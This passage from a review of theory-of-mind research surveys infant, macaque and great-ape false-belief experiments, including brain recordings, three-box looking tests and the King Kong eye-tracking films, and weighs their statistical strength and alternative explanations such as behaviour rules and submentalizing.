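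Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, looked for the same error by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. They tested 97 infants aged about nine months and 79 aged about 18 months. An object moved from one hiding place to another, and a curtain sometimes kept an agent from seeing the move. The object then reappeared from one of the two places.

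When the agent had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils were wider if the object came out of its real location. The data were about 16 times more likely if this difference was real than if it was not. The nine-month-olds showed no such difference when the agent had seen the move. The 18-month-olds showed the opposite reaction for less than a second, and before the object reappeared they looked mainly towards its real location.

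These studies provide reasonable evidence for an altercentric memory error at eight or nine months, although Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann is an author of both and no group without ties to the proposal has confirmed it yet. The evidence that self-awareness ends the bias is less direct. Tebbe and colleagues cite *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, in which Yeung, Askitis and colleagues found that infants who recognised themselves in a mirror showed more signs of mental conflict when an agent's view differed from their own. But Tebbe and colleagues' own study had too few infants to tell whether self-recognition was related to the memory error.

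The proposal is less successful at explaining the false-belief results that inspired it. Tebbe and colleagues also showed infants the agent reaching for the object. If a biased memory helps infants predict what a mistaken agent will do, the nine-month-olds should have expected her to reach towards the object's old location. Their pupil responses gave no evidence of this, and their reactions in the memory test did not predict their reactions to her reach. The 18-month-olds looked towards the object's real location before she reached, even when she was mistaken.

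If the memory error disappears by 12 months, it can't explain the results from Onishi and Baillargeon's 15-month-olds or Southgate's own two-year-olds.

### Brain recordings

Three studies have recorded brain activity in infants of six to eight months. In 2014, Southgate and Angelina Vernetti used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. A rhythm over the brain's movement areas weakens when people move or expect someone else to act. In six-month-olds, this rhythm weakened when an agent wrongly believed that a ball was in a box, but not when she wrongly believed that the box was empty. The infants apparently expected her to reach only if she thought the ball was there.

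This measure detects an expectation before the agent acts, without relying on where the infant looks. It doesn't show why the infant has that expectation. Infants would produce the same signal if they misremembered the ball as still in the box, or if they had learned that people reach for things where they last saw them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Tebbe and colleagues' finding that older infants did not predict a mistaken agent's reach.

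In 2015, Kampis, Kovács and two colleagues used EEG to study a fast brain rhythm that earlier research had linked to keeping a hidden object in mind. Eight-month-olds showed this rhythm when they could no longer see an object, and also when only another person could not see it. They also showed it when the object had gone but the other person wrongly believed it was still there. Kampis and Kovács take such findings to suggest that infants use partly the same system for their own view of the world and for other people's. This would explain how a bystander's belief could affect an infant's own expectations. But because the signal is similar in all these cases, researchers can't tell from it whether the infant attributes the object to the other person's mind or simply expects it to be there.

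Daniel Hyde and colleagues (2018) shone near-infrared light through the scalps of seven-month-olds to measure changes in blood oxygen, which rises where the brain is more active. They focused on the temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that responds in adults when they think about others' beliefs. In the infants, its response differed between videos in which a person had a true belief and videos in which she had a false one. The person's belief did not necessarily cause this difference. In adults, the same region also responds when something unexpected draws their attention, and the scenes had to differ in what the person saw to give her different beliefs.

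## Rhesus macaques: tracking what others know but not what they wrongly believe

Kovács and colleagues suggested that keeping track of a bystander's beliefs might be specific to humans. Laurie Santos, a psychologist at Yale, has tested this with several teams, using methods from infant research. They study free-ranging rhesus macaques at a field station on Cayo Santiago, Puerto Rico, where the monkeys are used to people setting up experiments in front of them. The monkeys seem to expect a well-informed person to search in the right place, but seem to have no expectation about where a mistaken person will search. A later eye-tracking study of Japanese macaques reached a different conclusion with far fewer animals.

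### A lemon and two boxes

In 2011, Marticorena, Santos and colleagues adapted Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment for monkeys. Yale Scientific's *Monkeys and Beliefs* describes a foam stage with a box at each end and a plastic lemon that rolled between them on a track. In one condition, the experimenter watched the lemon roll into box A, and the monkeys looked longer when she then reached into box B than when she reached into box A. In the false-belief condition, she saw the lemon go into box A, but a hinged screen then rose in front of her face and the lemon rolled across to box B. The monkeys looked equally long whichever box she reached into.

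Three-year-olds who fail the spoken test expect Sally to go to where the marble really is, whereas these monkeys had no expectation about where the mistaken experimenter would reach. If the monkeys had reasoned like the children, they would have looked longer when the experimenter reached into the empty box.

| What a monkey might expect | Longer look if she is well informed | Longer look if she is mistaken |
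|---|---|---|
| She searches where the lemon is | At a reach into box B | At a reach into box A, now empty |
| She searches where she thinks the lemon is | At a reach into box B | At a reach into box B, which holds the lemon |
| Nothing in particular, once she has missed a move | At a reach into box B | At neither |

Only the last row fits what the monkeys did. The middle column also shows why their success with a well-informed experimenter does not establish that they consider her mind, as Premack and Woodruff's critics pointed out in 1978. The better evidence is that their expectation disappeared when she could not see the lemon move.

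This result also bears on how to explain the infants' looking times. The monkeys would have looked longer when the mistaken experimenter reached into box B if they had followed the behaviour rule that people search where they last saw something, or if they had learned to associate her with the lemon and box A. Anyone who explains the infants' looking times in either way therefore has to say why monkeys react differently to nearly the same events. But the species may not differ, since the toddlers tested by Powell and colleagues also looked about equally long at both reaches.

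In 2014, Alia Martin and Santos adapted the ball-and-screen task to test whether an agent's belief affects what monkeys themselves expect to see. A monkey and a human agent watched an apple move back and forth between two boxes. Martin and Santos blocked the view of one or the other for part of the time, giving each a true or a false belief about where the apple was. One box then turned out to be empty. The monkeys looked longer when the apple was missing from the box where they should have expected it, so they were following the scene, but the agent's belief made no difference to how long they looked.

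This failure is better evidence about monkeys than about what is unique to humans. The infants' results in the original task may come from an altercentric memory error, which Manea and colleagues found had disappeared by 12 months, so a fair comparison would need monkeys at a stage of development similar to the infants'.

### When the fruit moves and comes back

A monkey that looks equally long at both reaches may understand that the experimenter doesn't know where the lemon is. That is how Scott and Baillargeon interpret equal looking in infants. But the monkey may instead have lost track of any connection between her and the lemon. Martin and Santos proposed this second explanation in 2016. They suggested that monkeys form "awareness relations", which link an agent to information that the monkey itself takes to be true. The link either exists or doesn't, and it ends if the object moves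 while the agent can't see it. The monkey then has no basis for predicting what the agent will do.

Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others’ ignorance?*, tested this with a case in which an experimenter misses an event but is still right about where an object is. The experimenter watched a plastic fruit go into a box, and then a screen blocked his view. In one condition, the fruit came out of the box and went straight back in. In the other, the box flipped open and shut, showing the monkey the fruit for about two seconds without moving it. The screen then dropped, and the experimenter reached into either the correct box or the wrong one. A monkey that kept track of what he knew should have expected him to choose correctly in both conditions.

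The team ran the experiment twice, with 144 monkeys and then 199, and each monkey saw only one version of the test. In the second experiment, they reversed the directions in which the fruit and box moved, in case movement towards the middle of the stage had drawn attention to the experimenter.

| What moved out of the experimenter's sight | Average look at wrong reach | Average look at correct reach |
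|---|---|---|
| Fruit, first experiment | 3.54 s | 3.64 s |
| Box, first experiment | 3.19 s | 2.32 s |
| Fruit, second experiment | 3.63 s | 3.62 s |
| Box, second experiment | 3.65 s | 2.36 s |

The monkeys expected a correct reach when only the box had moved, but not when the fruit had. A significant difference in one condition and none in the other doesn't establish that the conditions differ. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between them in the first experiment and a barely significant one in the second (p = 0.04). The team also lost about half the monkeys they approached, many of which walked off or stopped watching. The person who decided when to abandon a trial did not know the condition, so these losses are unlikely to have created the pattern.

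The fruit condition has the same structure as the true-belief version of the Sally story, in which Anne takes the marble out and puts it back. Chimpanzees had made a similar mistake in a 2008 study by Kaminski and colleagues. If a competitor had not seen someone lift a piece of food and put it back in the same place, the chimpanzees behaved as if the competitor no longer knew where it was.

Children aged four to six also fail some tests of this kind, though they pass the false-belief version. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy think the children suspect a trick because the question seems too easy. Horschler and colleagues doubt that anything similar explains the monkeys' results, since the scene with the moving box should have seemed just as trivial.

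These results count against the idea that monkeys work out exactly what an agent knows and doesn't know, but they don't show that monkeys have no notion of ignorance. A monkey might crudely treat anyone who misses a movement as ignorant, even if the movement changes nothing, and would then look equally long at both reaches. Horschler and colleagues also suggest that monkeys may remember what the agent saw at first but be unable to combine it with what he missed.

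### A third box

Equal looking could also mean that monkeys think the agent might search either where he last saw the apple or where it is now. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues distinguished this from having no expectation by adding a third box, behind a wall, that the apple never went near. Monkeys that expected the agent to choose one of the other two boxes should have been surprised if he reached into the third.

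In the first study, with 148 monkeys, a mistaken agent reached into one of three boxes, and the monkeys looked about equally long whichever box he reached into. But the agent had stared at the third box while the apple was moving, which might have suggested that he was interested in it. The second study, with 121 monkeys, therefore began by opening the third box to show both the monkey and the agent that it was empty. The monkeys still did not look longer when the agent reached into it. In the third study, with 150 monkeys, the agent saw all the apple's movements, and the monkeys did look longer when he reached into the third box.

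Royka and colleagues conclude that monkeys make no prediction about a mistaken agent, and suggest that human infants may have the same limitation. In the second study, the monkeys seem to have stopped using anything the agent had seen, which is a broader failure than the idea of awareness relations seems to predict. The agent had seen that the third box was empty, and nothing about that box changed afterwards. If monkeys lose only the link between the agent and the apple, they should still have expected him to avoid that box.

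A screen alone does not explain the failure, although the monkeys might also have found the scenes with a screen harder to follow than those in the third study, which had none. Horschler's monkeys kept their expectation after a screen had blocked the experimenter's view, as long as the fruit stayed still.

### Japanese macaques watching films

Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions*, used anticipatory looking instead. They showed eight Japanese macaques films based on Southgate's test of toddlers and a later test of great apes. In one film, an actor competed with another man for a toy. In another, he pursued the man himself, who hid in a box. A third film closely followed the puppet scene made for toddlers. In each film, the target left the scene while the actor couldn't see it, so both hiding places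 were empty when he came back.

The monkeys watched 52 of these test films in total, 40 of which used FB2, the condition in which the agent misses both the move and the removal. Their first looks went more often to the place where the agent should have expected the target than to the other place, and this difference was significant with the eight monkeys as the unit of analysis (p = 0.022). The differential looking score also favoured the expected place. In FB1, which only two monkeys saw, the first-look result was just significant, but the differential looking score was not.

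If the result is sound, these monkeys passed the condition in which toddlers and even children of about five tend to look at the wrong window. Although they can't have done so by looking at the target's last hiding place, they might have followed the rule that people search where they last saw something. Hayashi and colleagues reject this explanation because of a control experiment with apes, but they did not run that control with their monkeys.

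Another result is harder to reconcile with an understanding of belief. In the familiarisation films, the actor knew where the target was, yet the monkeys came to anticipate his reach only as they saw more of these films. If they could work out what a mistaken actor would do, they should have found a well-informed actor at least as easy to predict. Hayashi and colleagues point out that apes and infants don't always anticipate simple actions either, but the same failure to anticipate undermined Southgate's test when the original researchers repeated it.

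Hayashi and colleagues offer three reasons why their results differ from those with rhesus macaques:

- Monkeys in looking-time tests might find it equally striking when an agent reaches into the wrong box because she has been deceived and when she reaches unexpectedly into the right one.
- Those tests left the fruit in one of the boxes, which might have obscured a weak expectation about the agent.
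- The rhesus macaques may have paid less attention. In the 2011 and 2014 studies, the researchers excluded more than half the monkeys for lack of interest, whereas the Japanese macaques failed to look at either place in only about 20% of trials.

The second explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the three-box results. The apple was not in the third box, and rhesus macaques still showed no surprise when a mistaken agent reached into it. The two sets of studies also differ in species and training, so only testing the same monkeys with both methods could show whether the method matters.

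### Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex

The team then tested whether the monkeys' gaze depended on the medial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain. In people, this area is active during many tasks that involve thinking about others' minds. The researchers used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor called hM4Di. The drug clozapine N-oxide acts on this receptor and temporarily reduces the neurons' activity. They treated five monkeys, including three from the first part of the study, and injected one of the five on only one side of the brain.

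After receiving the drug, these monkeys stopped looking first, or for longer, at the place that matched the actor's false belief. The preference remained when monkeys received the drug before they had the receptor, and when monkeys with the receptor received salt water instead. The drug did not stop them from following moving targets or looking at places where a target was hidden, so they had not lost interest or forgotten what they had seen.

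The evidence is weaker when the conditions are compared directly. Four monkeys received the drug both with and without the receptor, and the difference in their first looks was significant (p = 0.036). The comparison with all the control conditions combined was just short of significant (p = 0.051), and neither comparison of looking scores was close to significant.

Unlike brain imaging, this experiment provides causal evidence. A scan can show that an area is active during a false-belief test, but that activity might be a by-product. If silencing the area changes where a monkey looks, the area contributes to the behaviour, though not necessarily by representing beliefs. Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues (2021), in *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, review evidence that some neurons in monkeys' frontal cortex represent other individuals' actions separately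 from the monkey's own. Silencing such neurons could disrupt any prediction of what an actor will do, including one based on a behaviour rule. To test whether the effect is specific to false beliefs, researchers would need to check whether the same monkeys could still anticipate a well-informed actor's reach with the area silenced.

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the study. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) left false belief out of their tests in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, saying there was no current evidence that macaques understand it. This overlooks a positive result, though it comes from very few animals.

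### Is knowledge more basic than belief?

The evidence that macaques track what others know is stronger. Schwob and colleagues tested 60 rhesus macaques and 40 Barbary macaques, a more tolerant species, and 95 of the 100 completed a two-box test with a well-informed experimenter. Both species succeeded to a similar degree, and both also succeeded in a version of Woodward's two-toy test of goals. Each monkey saw the events in a fixed order, which makes individuals easier to compare but makes it harder to separate surprise from declining attention.

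*Do rhesus macaques, Macaca mulatta, understand what others know when gaze following?* supports the same conclusion with a different measure. Monkeys saw a person look into the distance as if surprised. They were quicker to look for something else that might have surprised him if he had already seen the first object in his line of sight, since that object was then unlikely to be the cause.

In 2021, Jonathan Phillips, Santos and colleagues drew on research with primates, children and adults to argue that representing knowledge is more basic than representing belief. Many philosophers have treated knowledge as a true belief that meets some further condition, which suggests that nobody can think of others as knowing things without first thinking of them as believing things. In Phillips and colleagues' view, a monkey or a young child can understand that someone knows where the food is without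 having any concept of belief.

*Actual Knowledge*, a reply to commentators, argues that to see someone as knowing something is to relate her mind to the actual world. This would explain why attributing knowledge doesn't help predict what a mistaken agent will do, since there is no fact to relate her mind to. It would also explain why people learn from those who know more than they do. A child who sees that her mother has looked inside a box can treat her as knowing what is in it, even if the child doesn't know.

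Horschler's result with the returning fruit fits this account well. The experimenter was right about where the fruit was, but partly by luck, and philosophers since Edmund Gettier have argued that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. A monkey that represents only knowledge might therefore stop expecting him to search in the right place, even though his belief was still true.

However, monkeys may represent something too limited to count as knowledge. An awareness relation links an agent only to information the monkey already has, whereas people can recognise that someone else knows something they themselves don't. The two-box experiments can't distinguish these abilities, because the monkey always saw everything the experimenter saw. If monkeys represent only awareness relations, the studies show that something simpler than belief comes first, but not that it is the ordinary concept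 of knowledge.

Another objection is that knowledge may seem more basic only because tests of it are easier for the subject. When an agent is well informed, her view agrees with the subject's, but when she is mistaken, the subject has to keep two conflicting views in mind. Monkeys might therefore be able to represent beliefs but fail when the views conflict. The experiment with the returning fruit counts against this explanation, because the monkeys and the experimenter agreed about where the fruit was, yet the monkeys still showed no expectation about where he would reach.

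## Great apes and the King Kong videos: Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016)

For years, great apes, much like rhesus macaques, took account of what others knew but failed every test in which someone was mistaken. In 2016, a team working in Germany and Japan reported a different result. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films of a man in conflict with someone in a gorilla suit, and the apes tended to look towards where the man wrongly expected to find what he was looking for.

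### Failures in food-choice tasks

In the 1990s, the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who later joined the 2016 study, doubted that apes understood minds at all. Call and Tomasello (2008) recall that chimpanzees begged as readily from people with buckets over their heads as from people facing them.

*A nonverbal false belief task* (1999) tested whether apes and children understand false beliefs. One person hid a reward in one of two boxes while a helper watched, without letting the ape see which box held it. The helper left, and the first person swapped the boxes' positions in front of the ape. When the helper returned, she marked the box that now stood where she had seen the reward hidden, so the ape had to choose the other box to get the reward. None of the seven apes succeeded, although they passed control trials that tested the skills the task required. Five-year-old children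 passed, and children's scores closely matched their scores on a spoken false-belief test.

Most of these failures came from tasks in which apes had to communicate with helpful humans, whereas fieldworkers' stories of clever apes usually involved competition with other apes. In 2001, Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello therefore made two chimpanzees compete for food that only the lower-ranking one could see. She went for it if her rival had not seen someone hide it, and stayed away if he had. In another experiment, lower-ranking chimpanzees took food that the rival had seen hidden if someone had since moved it while he wasn't looking. So they didn't avoid all food he had looked at, but they might have learned to avoid food that was still where a dominant animal had looked at it.

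In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested this explanation with a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. The subject saw an experimenter put food in two of the buckets, but her competitor saw food go into only one of them. When the competitor chose first, out of her sight, he would probably take the food he knew about, so she should choose the other bucket with food. When she chose first, it didn't matter what he had seen. The ten chimpanzees chose the food that only they knew about more often when they went second. An animal that avoided places where its rival had looked at food would have done so regardless of the order.

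In the false-belief version, the experimenter misled the competitor by pretending to put food in one bucket while putting it in another. Six-year-old children took his mistake into account, but chimpanzees did not. Apes also chose wrongly in *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009). In one of its two versions, however, they looked more often at the container they had not chosen when the competitor was mistaken than when he was well informed. This might have reflected an uncertain understanding that their choices did not reveal, which was a good reason to try measuring gaze.

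### A man with a stick and a stolen stone

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) adapted Southgate's test of toddlers. They replaced the puppet and ball with fights and thefts, which they hoped would hold an ape's attention. Most of the apes sipped diluted juice from a tube while they watched, which kept their heads fairly still for the eye tracker.

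In the first film, a man stands between two haystacks with openings in them. A person in a King Kong costume hits him on the back. The man runs through a door to fetch a long stick and returns in time to see King Kong hide in one of the haystacks. He walks up between the haystacks, pauses and hits the one King Kong is in. A second familiarisation trial repeats the scene with the other haystack.

The test trial has two versions, which follow Southgate's FB1 and FB2:

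- **FB1:** The man watches King Kong hide in one haystack and then move to the other. The man goes to fetch his stick, and King Kong runs away.
- **FB2:** The man watches King Kong hide in one haystack and goes to fetch his stick. King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away.

The man comes back with the stick and walks towards the middle. Both haystacks flash and a bell rings, and the film ends before he strikes.

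In the second film, the man is behind a mesh wall, and King Kong steals a stone from him and hides it under one of two boxes. The boxes stand on a plate that the man can pull towards him with a string. In the familiarisation trials, he pulls in the plate and turns over the correct box. In the test trial, King Kong moves the stone to the other box either before he scares the man away (FB1) or afterwards (FB2), then removes it while the man is away. The man returns and starts to pull in the plate.

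In both films, the researchers recorded whether the ape looked first at the target, where the man should have expected to find King Kong or the stone, or at the distractor. They counted looks during the 4.5 seconds in which he approached or pulled. Each ape saw only one version of each test.

### Seventeen of twenty-two

The team tested 40 apes with the haystack film and 30 with the box film, 29 of whom had also seen the haystack film. Across the two experiments, apes looked first at the target 37 times and at the distractor 15 times. The table also includes a repeat of the haystack test, in which the same apes saw whichever of FB1 and FB2 they had not seen before.

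| Test | Apes tested | Looked at neither place | Looked first at target | Looked first at distractor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.098 |
| Haystacks, repeated | 40 | 9 | 19 | 12 | 0.28 |
| Boxes | 30 | 8 | 17 | 5 | 0.016 |

The p values come from a binomial test. For the boxes, suppose each of the 22 apes that looked at either box chose at random, equally likely to look at the target or the distractor. There are 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely outcomes. Exactly 17 apes look at the target in 26,334 of them, and 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 apes do so in 7,315, 1,540, 231, 22 and 1. These add up to 35,443, so the chance of 17 or more looks at the target is 35,443 ÷ 4,194,304, or about 0.0085. A majority of that size for the distractor would have been just as surprising, so the researchers doubled the figure, which gives just under 0.017.

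The result is only narrowly significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. If one of the 17 apes had looked first at the other box, the p value would have been 0.052.

Krupenye and colleagues' strongest result comes from the 29 apes that took part in both experiments. These apes made significantly more first looks at the target than at the distractor (p = 0.001), and the difference was also significant for FB1 and FB2 separately (p = 0.046 and p = 0.031). The FB2 result is more interesting because toddlers in the replication attempts tended to look at the wrong window in that condition.

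### How strong is the evidence?

About a quarter of the apes looked at neither place. Leaving them out doesn't favour the target, because they were neither right nor wrong, but it does limit what the result shows. Only 17 of the 30 apes that saw the boxes, and 20 of the 40 that saw the haystacks, visibly predicted what a mistaken man would do. Those that looked at neither place may have had no expectation, or may have been watching the man.

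The haystack experiment on its own doesn't establish that apes anticipate the man's mistake. Its p value of 0.098 means that random looking would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, and the repeat gave an even weaker result. The combined result of the two rounds was significant (p = 0.039), but both used the same animals and the same film. In the FB2 version of the haystack film, apes also looked at the target and the distractor for nearly the same time on average (339 and 335 milliseconds). With the boxes, the averages were 341 and 107 milliseconds.

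Another difficulty is that the apes' first looks were not reliably better than chance in familiarisation, when the man knew where to go. With the haystacks, 21 apes looked first at the correct place and 14 at the wrong one in the first trial, and 18 and 15 in the second. With the boxes, the numbers were 13 and 13, then 16 and 10. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that the apes needed these trials to learn what the man does. When they excluded seven apes that had not looked first at the correct place in the second familiarisation trial of either film, the combined result was still significant (p = 0.017). But this criterion is easy to meet, because an ape that looked at one of the places at random in the second trial of each film would pass three times out of four.

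The team also tried some versions that didn't work. When King Kong was the one searching and the man was hiding, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither place, apparently because they kept watching King Kong. Eleven apes in Japan saw an early cut of the box film, and five of them looked at neither box. The researchers decided that the film was too long, split it over two days and used the new version only with apes in Leipzig. They don't report which way the other six apes in Japan had looked. The revision was sensible, but it means that the box result, the only clearly significant one from a single experiment, comes from the second attempt at the procedure and from one group of animals.

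The results also provide little evidence about each species separately. Bonobos favoured the target by nine to three with the haystacks and split four to four with the boxes. Chimpanzees favoured it by ten to seven with the haystacks and eight to one with the boxes. Only one of the seven orangutans looked at either haystack, but all five that looked at a box chose the target. The researchers found no significant difference between species, but with so few animals they could have detected only a very large one.

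### What the films rule out

The design keeps the main safeguards of Southgate's test. The two conditions together rule out the explanation that apes habitually look at the first or last hiding place. Both places end up empty, so apes also can't succeed just by expecting an ignorant man to search in the wrong place.

Unlike Southgate's team, the researchers also varied which side was correct within each condition, so the result couldn't come from a preference for one side or a habit of looking where the man last searched. Twelve adults who watched only the man's approach or pull couldn't tell which side he would choose.

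Only the box film controls for the possibility that apes look at the last place the man was attending to. In FB1 of that film, King Kong touches the distractor box while the man watches. In both conditions of the haystack film, the last haystack the man watches is the correct one, so an ape could pass by remembering where he last attended.

Neither film rules out the possibility that the apes used a behaviour rule, namely that people search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues concede this, writing that at minimum the apes expected the man to search where he last saw the object, even though the apes knew it was gone. They argue that the apes are unlikely to have learned a rule for such odd situations, since none had seen a man attack a haystack before. But the rule is general, so an ape that had learned it from years of watching keepers and other apes look for food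 could also apply it to a haystack.

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, including Call and Tomasello, 2017) makes the same point about the 2016 films. Kano et al. (2019) later designed a gaze test to challenge the rule.

### The green shirt and the green semicircle

Heyes (2017), in *Apes Submentalise*, doubted that the apes needed even a rule about people. She proposed that they were submentalizing, which means predicting behaviour through general processes of attention, learning and memory that did not evolve for understanding others. In the box film, the man wears a bright green shirt. When the green returns, it may remind the ape of where the stone was when the green was last there. The ape would then look at that box without expecting the man to do anything. Heyes also suggested that the arrangement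 of the green shape, boxes and stone could direct the ape's attention in a similar way.

Heyes's explanation fits both conditions, because the target is always the box that held the stone when the man left. It also avoids a problem with her account of Southgate's toddlers, which depended on their overlooking the ball's movements while the woman was turned away. Eye tracking showed that the apes watched the stone move while the man was away. Heyes praised the study for checking this, but pointed out that eye tracking can't show what an ape later remembers.

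As she had for infants, Heyes proposed a control without agents, this time with coloured shapes in place of the actors. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues followed her suggestion in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). They replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle, and showed the new film to 43 apes, 26 of which had been in the original study.

The apes followed the events closely, but only 22 of the 43 looked at either box at the end, and 14 of these looked first at the target, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.28). In the original, 22 of 30 had looked at either box. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017) cited the new result in their reply to Heyes, *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, together with the earlier finding that apes predict the goal of a hand but not of a mechanical claw. They also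 objected that Heyes needs a different low-level mechanism for each experiment, whereas an understanding of others' minds would explain them all.

The control is weaker evidence than this suggests. The researchers did not test whether apes chose the target less often with shapes than with actors, and the difference between 14 and 17 out of 22 is far from significant (p = 0.51 on Fisher's exact test, treating the two groups as separate). With shapes, 64% of the apes that looked chose the target first, compared with 67% and 61% with the haystacks and real actors. These rates are so similar that it is hard to count the shape result as a failure and the haystack results as a success.

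The drop in the number of apes that looked at all is more informative. Apes that expected the man to do something may have expected nothing from a semicircle. But they may have found the shapes dull once nobody was fighting, and bored apes would make few looks whichever explanation is right. Heyes's proposal remains possible, although nobody has shown that a returning colour guides apes' eyes in this way. The clearest test would be to show each ape both kinds of film over many trials and compare the results directly.

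### Do bonobos know when someone doesn't know?

Martin and Santos had argued that monkeys represent what others are aware of, but not their ignorance or mistakes. Most experiments on apes' understanding of knowledge, including Hare's, are open to the same interpretation. A chimpanzee that avoids food its rival knows about must register the rival's knowledge, but it can take food the rival doesn't know about without thinking about the rival's ignorance.

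In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) looked for behaviour that a partner's ignorance should prompt. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, sat one at a time across a table from a human partner. A second experimenter hid food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. In the familiarisation trials, the partner watched too, and then uncovered the food without any help. In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was hidden. The barrier either had a window he could see through or blocked his view. He then waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was.

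Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. Their odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not seen the food being hidden (p = 0.004). They also pointed sooner, but this partly reflects the same result, because trials without a point counted as the full ten seconds. When they did point, they usually chose the right cup. In a further test, only Nyota took part, and he pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so he was not just reaching for the food.

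The partner behaved the same way in both conditions, an advantage over earlier fieldwork. In 2012, Catherine Crockford and colleagues found that wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when nearby group members didn't know about it, but the callers might have been reacting to the others' behavior. In comments to Michigan Public (2025), Crockford called the bonobo study a "valuable contribution." She noted that at least two of the three animals showed the effect, and said that more individuals would be welcome.

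In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025), Tibor Tauzin argues that the bonobos may only have learned when pointing gets them food. He points out that trials with a window were almost identical to familiarisation, in which the bonobos got the food without pointing. When the barrier blocked the partner's view, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye had found no sign of learning during the experiment, which is evidence against the bonobos having worked this out as they went along. But the bonobos could still have picked up a habit of pointing from people before the study, then suppressed it only in the familiar situation. Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested a larger group of apes without any such training. Those apes could adjust where they pointed, but they did not do so to inform a partner who was ignorant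 or mistaken, whereas human infants did.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos pointed to change what the partner would do, but argue that they need not have thought he was ignorant. They compare the bonobo to a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window and points at the key lying outside. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but pointing might help. Similarly, a bonobo might recognise when a partner knows where the food is, and otherwise assume nothing about what he knows. Royka and Santos would be convinced that apes attribute ignorance if apes expected an ignorant person to look for information, or were surprised when he found food at the first attempt in one of 50 places.

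Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, agreed that their experiment can't exclude this. They still think it's more likely that the bonobos expected the partner to miss the food, because they think there is good evidence that apes track beliefs. Their interpretation of the pointing study therefore depends partly on the King Kong films, so the study doesn't provide separate support for the films' findings. The partner behind the barrier also had no belief about where the food was, so even an ape that fully understood his ignorance might not understand a false belief.

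### Has anyone else repeated it?

As of May 2025, no independent group appears to have repeated the 2016 experiment with apes. In their reply that month, Townrow and Krupenye listed the studies they regard as evidence that apes track beliefs: the original experiment, the 2019 gaze study by much of the same team, the helping study, which shares two authors with the original (Call and Tomasello), and a 2022 study of chimpanzees by Lurz and colleagues. Hayashi and colleagues used similar films with Japanese macaques, but a result in a few monkeys can't confirm the result in apes.

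The studies share animals as well as researchers. Twenty of the 34 apes in the first helping experiment also took part in the 2016 study, as did 26 of the 43 that watched the shapes. This overlap is hard to avoid because few institutions have both enough apes and the equipment to track their eyes. But Southgate's test of toddlers, on which the King Kong films are based, also produced a clear result with about 20 subjects, and other laboratories failed to replicate it with new children.

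## Blindfold and barrier tests: does the subject use its own experience of seeing?

Apes could pass the King Kong test by using the behaviour rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, as Carla Krachun and the philosopher Robert Lurz pointed out in Scientific American's *Chimps May Be Capable of Comprehending the Minds of Others*. In several experiments, researchers have tried to exclude this explanation by giving subjects their own experience of a blindfold, mask or barrier, then testing whether they use that experience to work out what someone else can see.

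### One rule for every result

In 2005, Perner and Ruffman raised the same objection to Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment. They argued that infants could use a rule linking where someone looked to where she will go, without representing what she believes.

This rule makes the right prediction in every test described so far in which an agent misses an object's move. It predicts that Sally will go to her basket, and that the man will hit the haystack where he last saw King Kong. It makes no prediction about an agent who never saw the object, so it also fits the expectation that an ignorant agent will search nowhere in particular. Adding boxes or taking the object away doesn't show whether a subject is using the rule or understands belief, because the agent's belief also depends on where she last saw the object.

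The difficulty goes beyond this rule. Nobody can observe a belief, so an ape that attributes one to the man must infer it from something visible, such as his facing the box when the stone went in, and then use that belief to predict what he will do. An ape that has learned how people's looking relates to their later searching can make the same prediction without attributing a belief.

According to the online magazine Berfrois, Lurz argues that every earlier experiment on mindreading in animals, whether run or only proposed, has some version of this problem. In Hare's food competition, for example, a low-ranking chimpanzee might take food from behind a barrier because the barrier blocks the line between her rival's eyes and the food, without considering what he sees.

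Southgate's team objected that children would need too many such rules, but Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk explain in their 2003 article *Chimpanzee minds* how a few might be enough. A chimpanzee could group pursed lips and bristling hair under one abstract category, "threat display", learn what usually follows and act accordingly. "Gaze" could be another category. Povinelli has since concluded that comparative psychologists' current approaches are "doomed to failure".

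Heyes considers the problem difficult but solvable. Unless a behaviour rule is innate, the subject must have learned it by watching others. Researchers can therefore try to create a situation in which the subject has learned nothing useful from watching others.

### Red goggles and blue goggles

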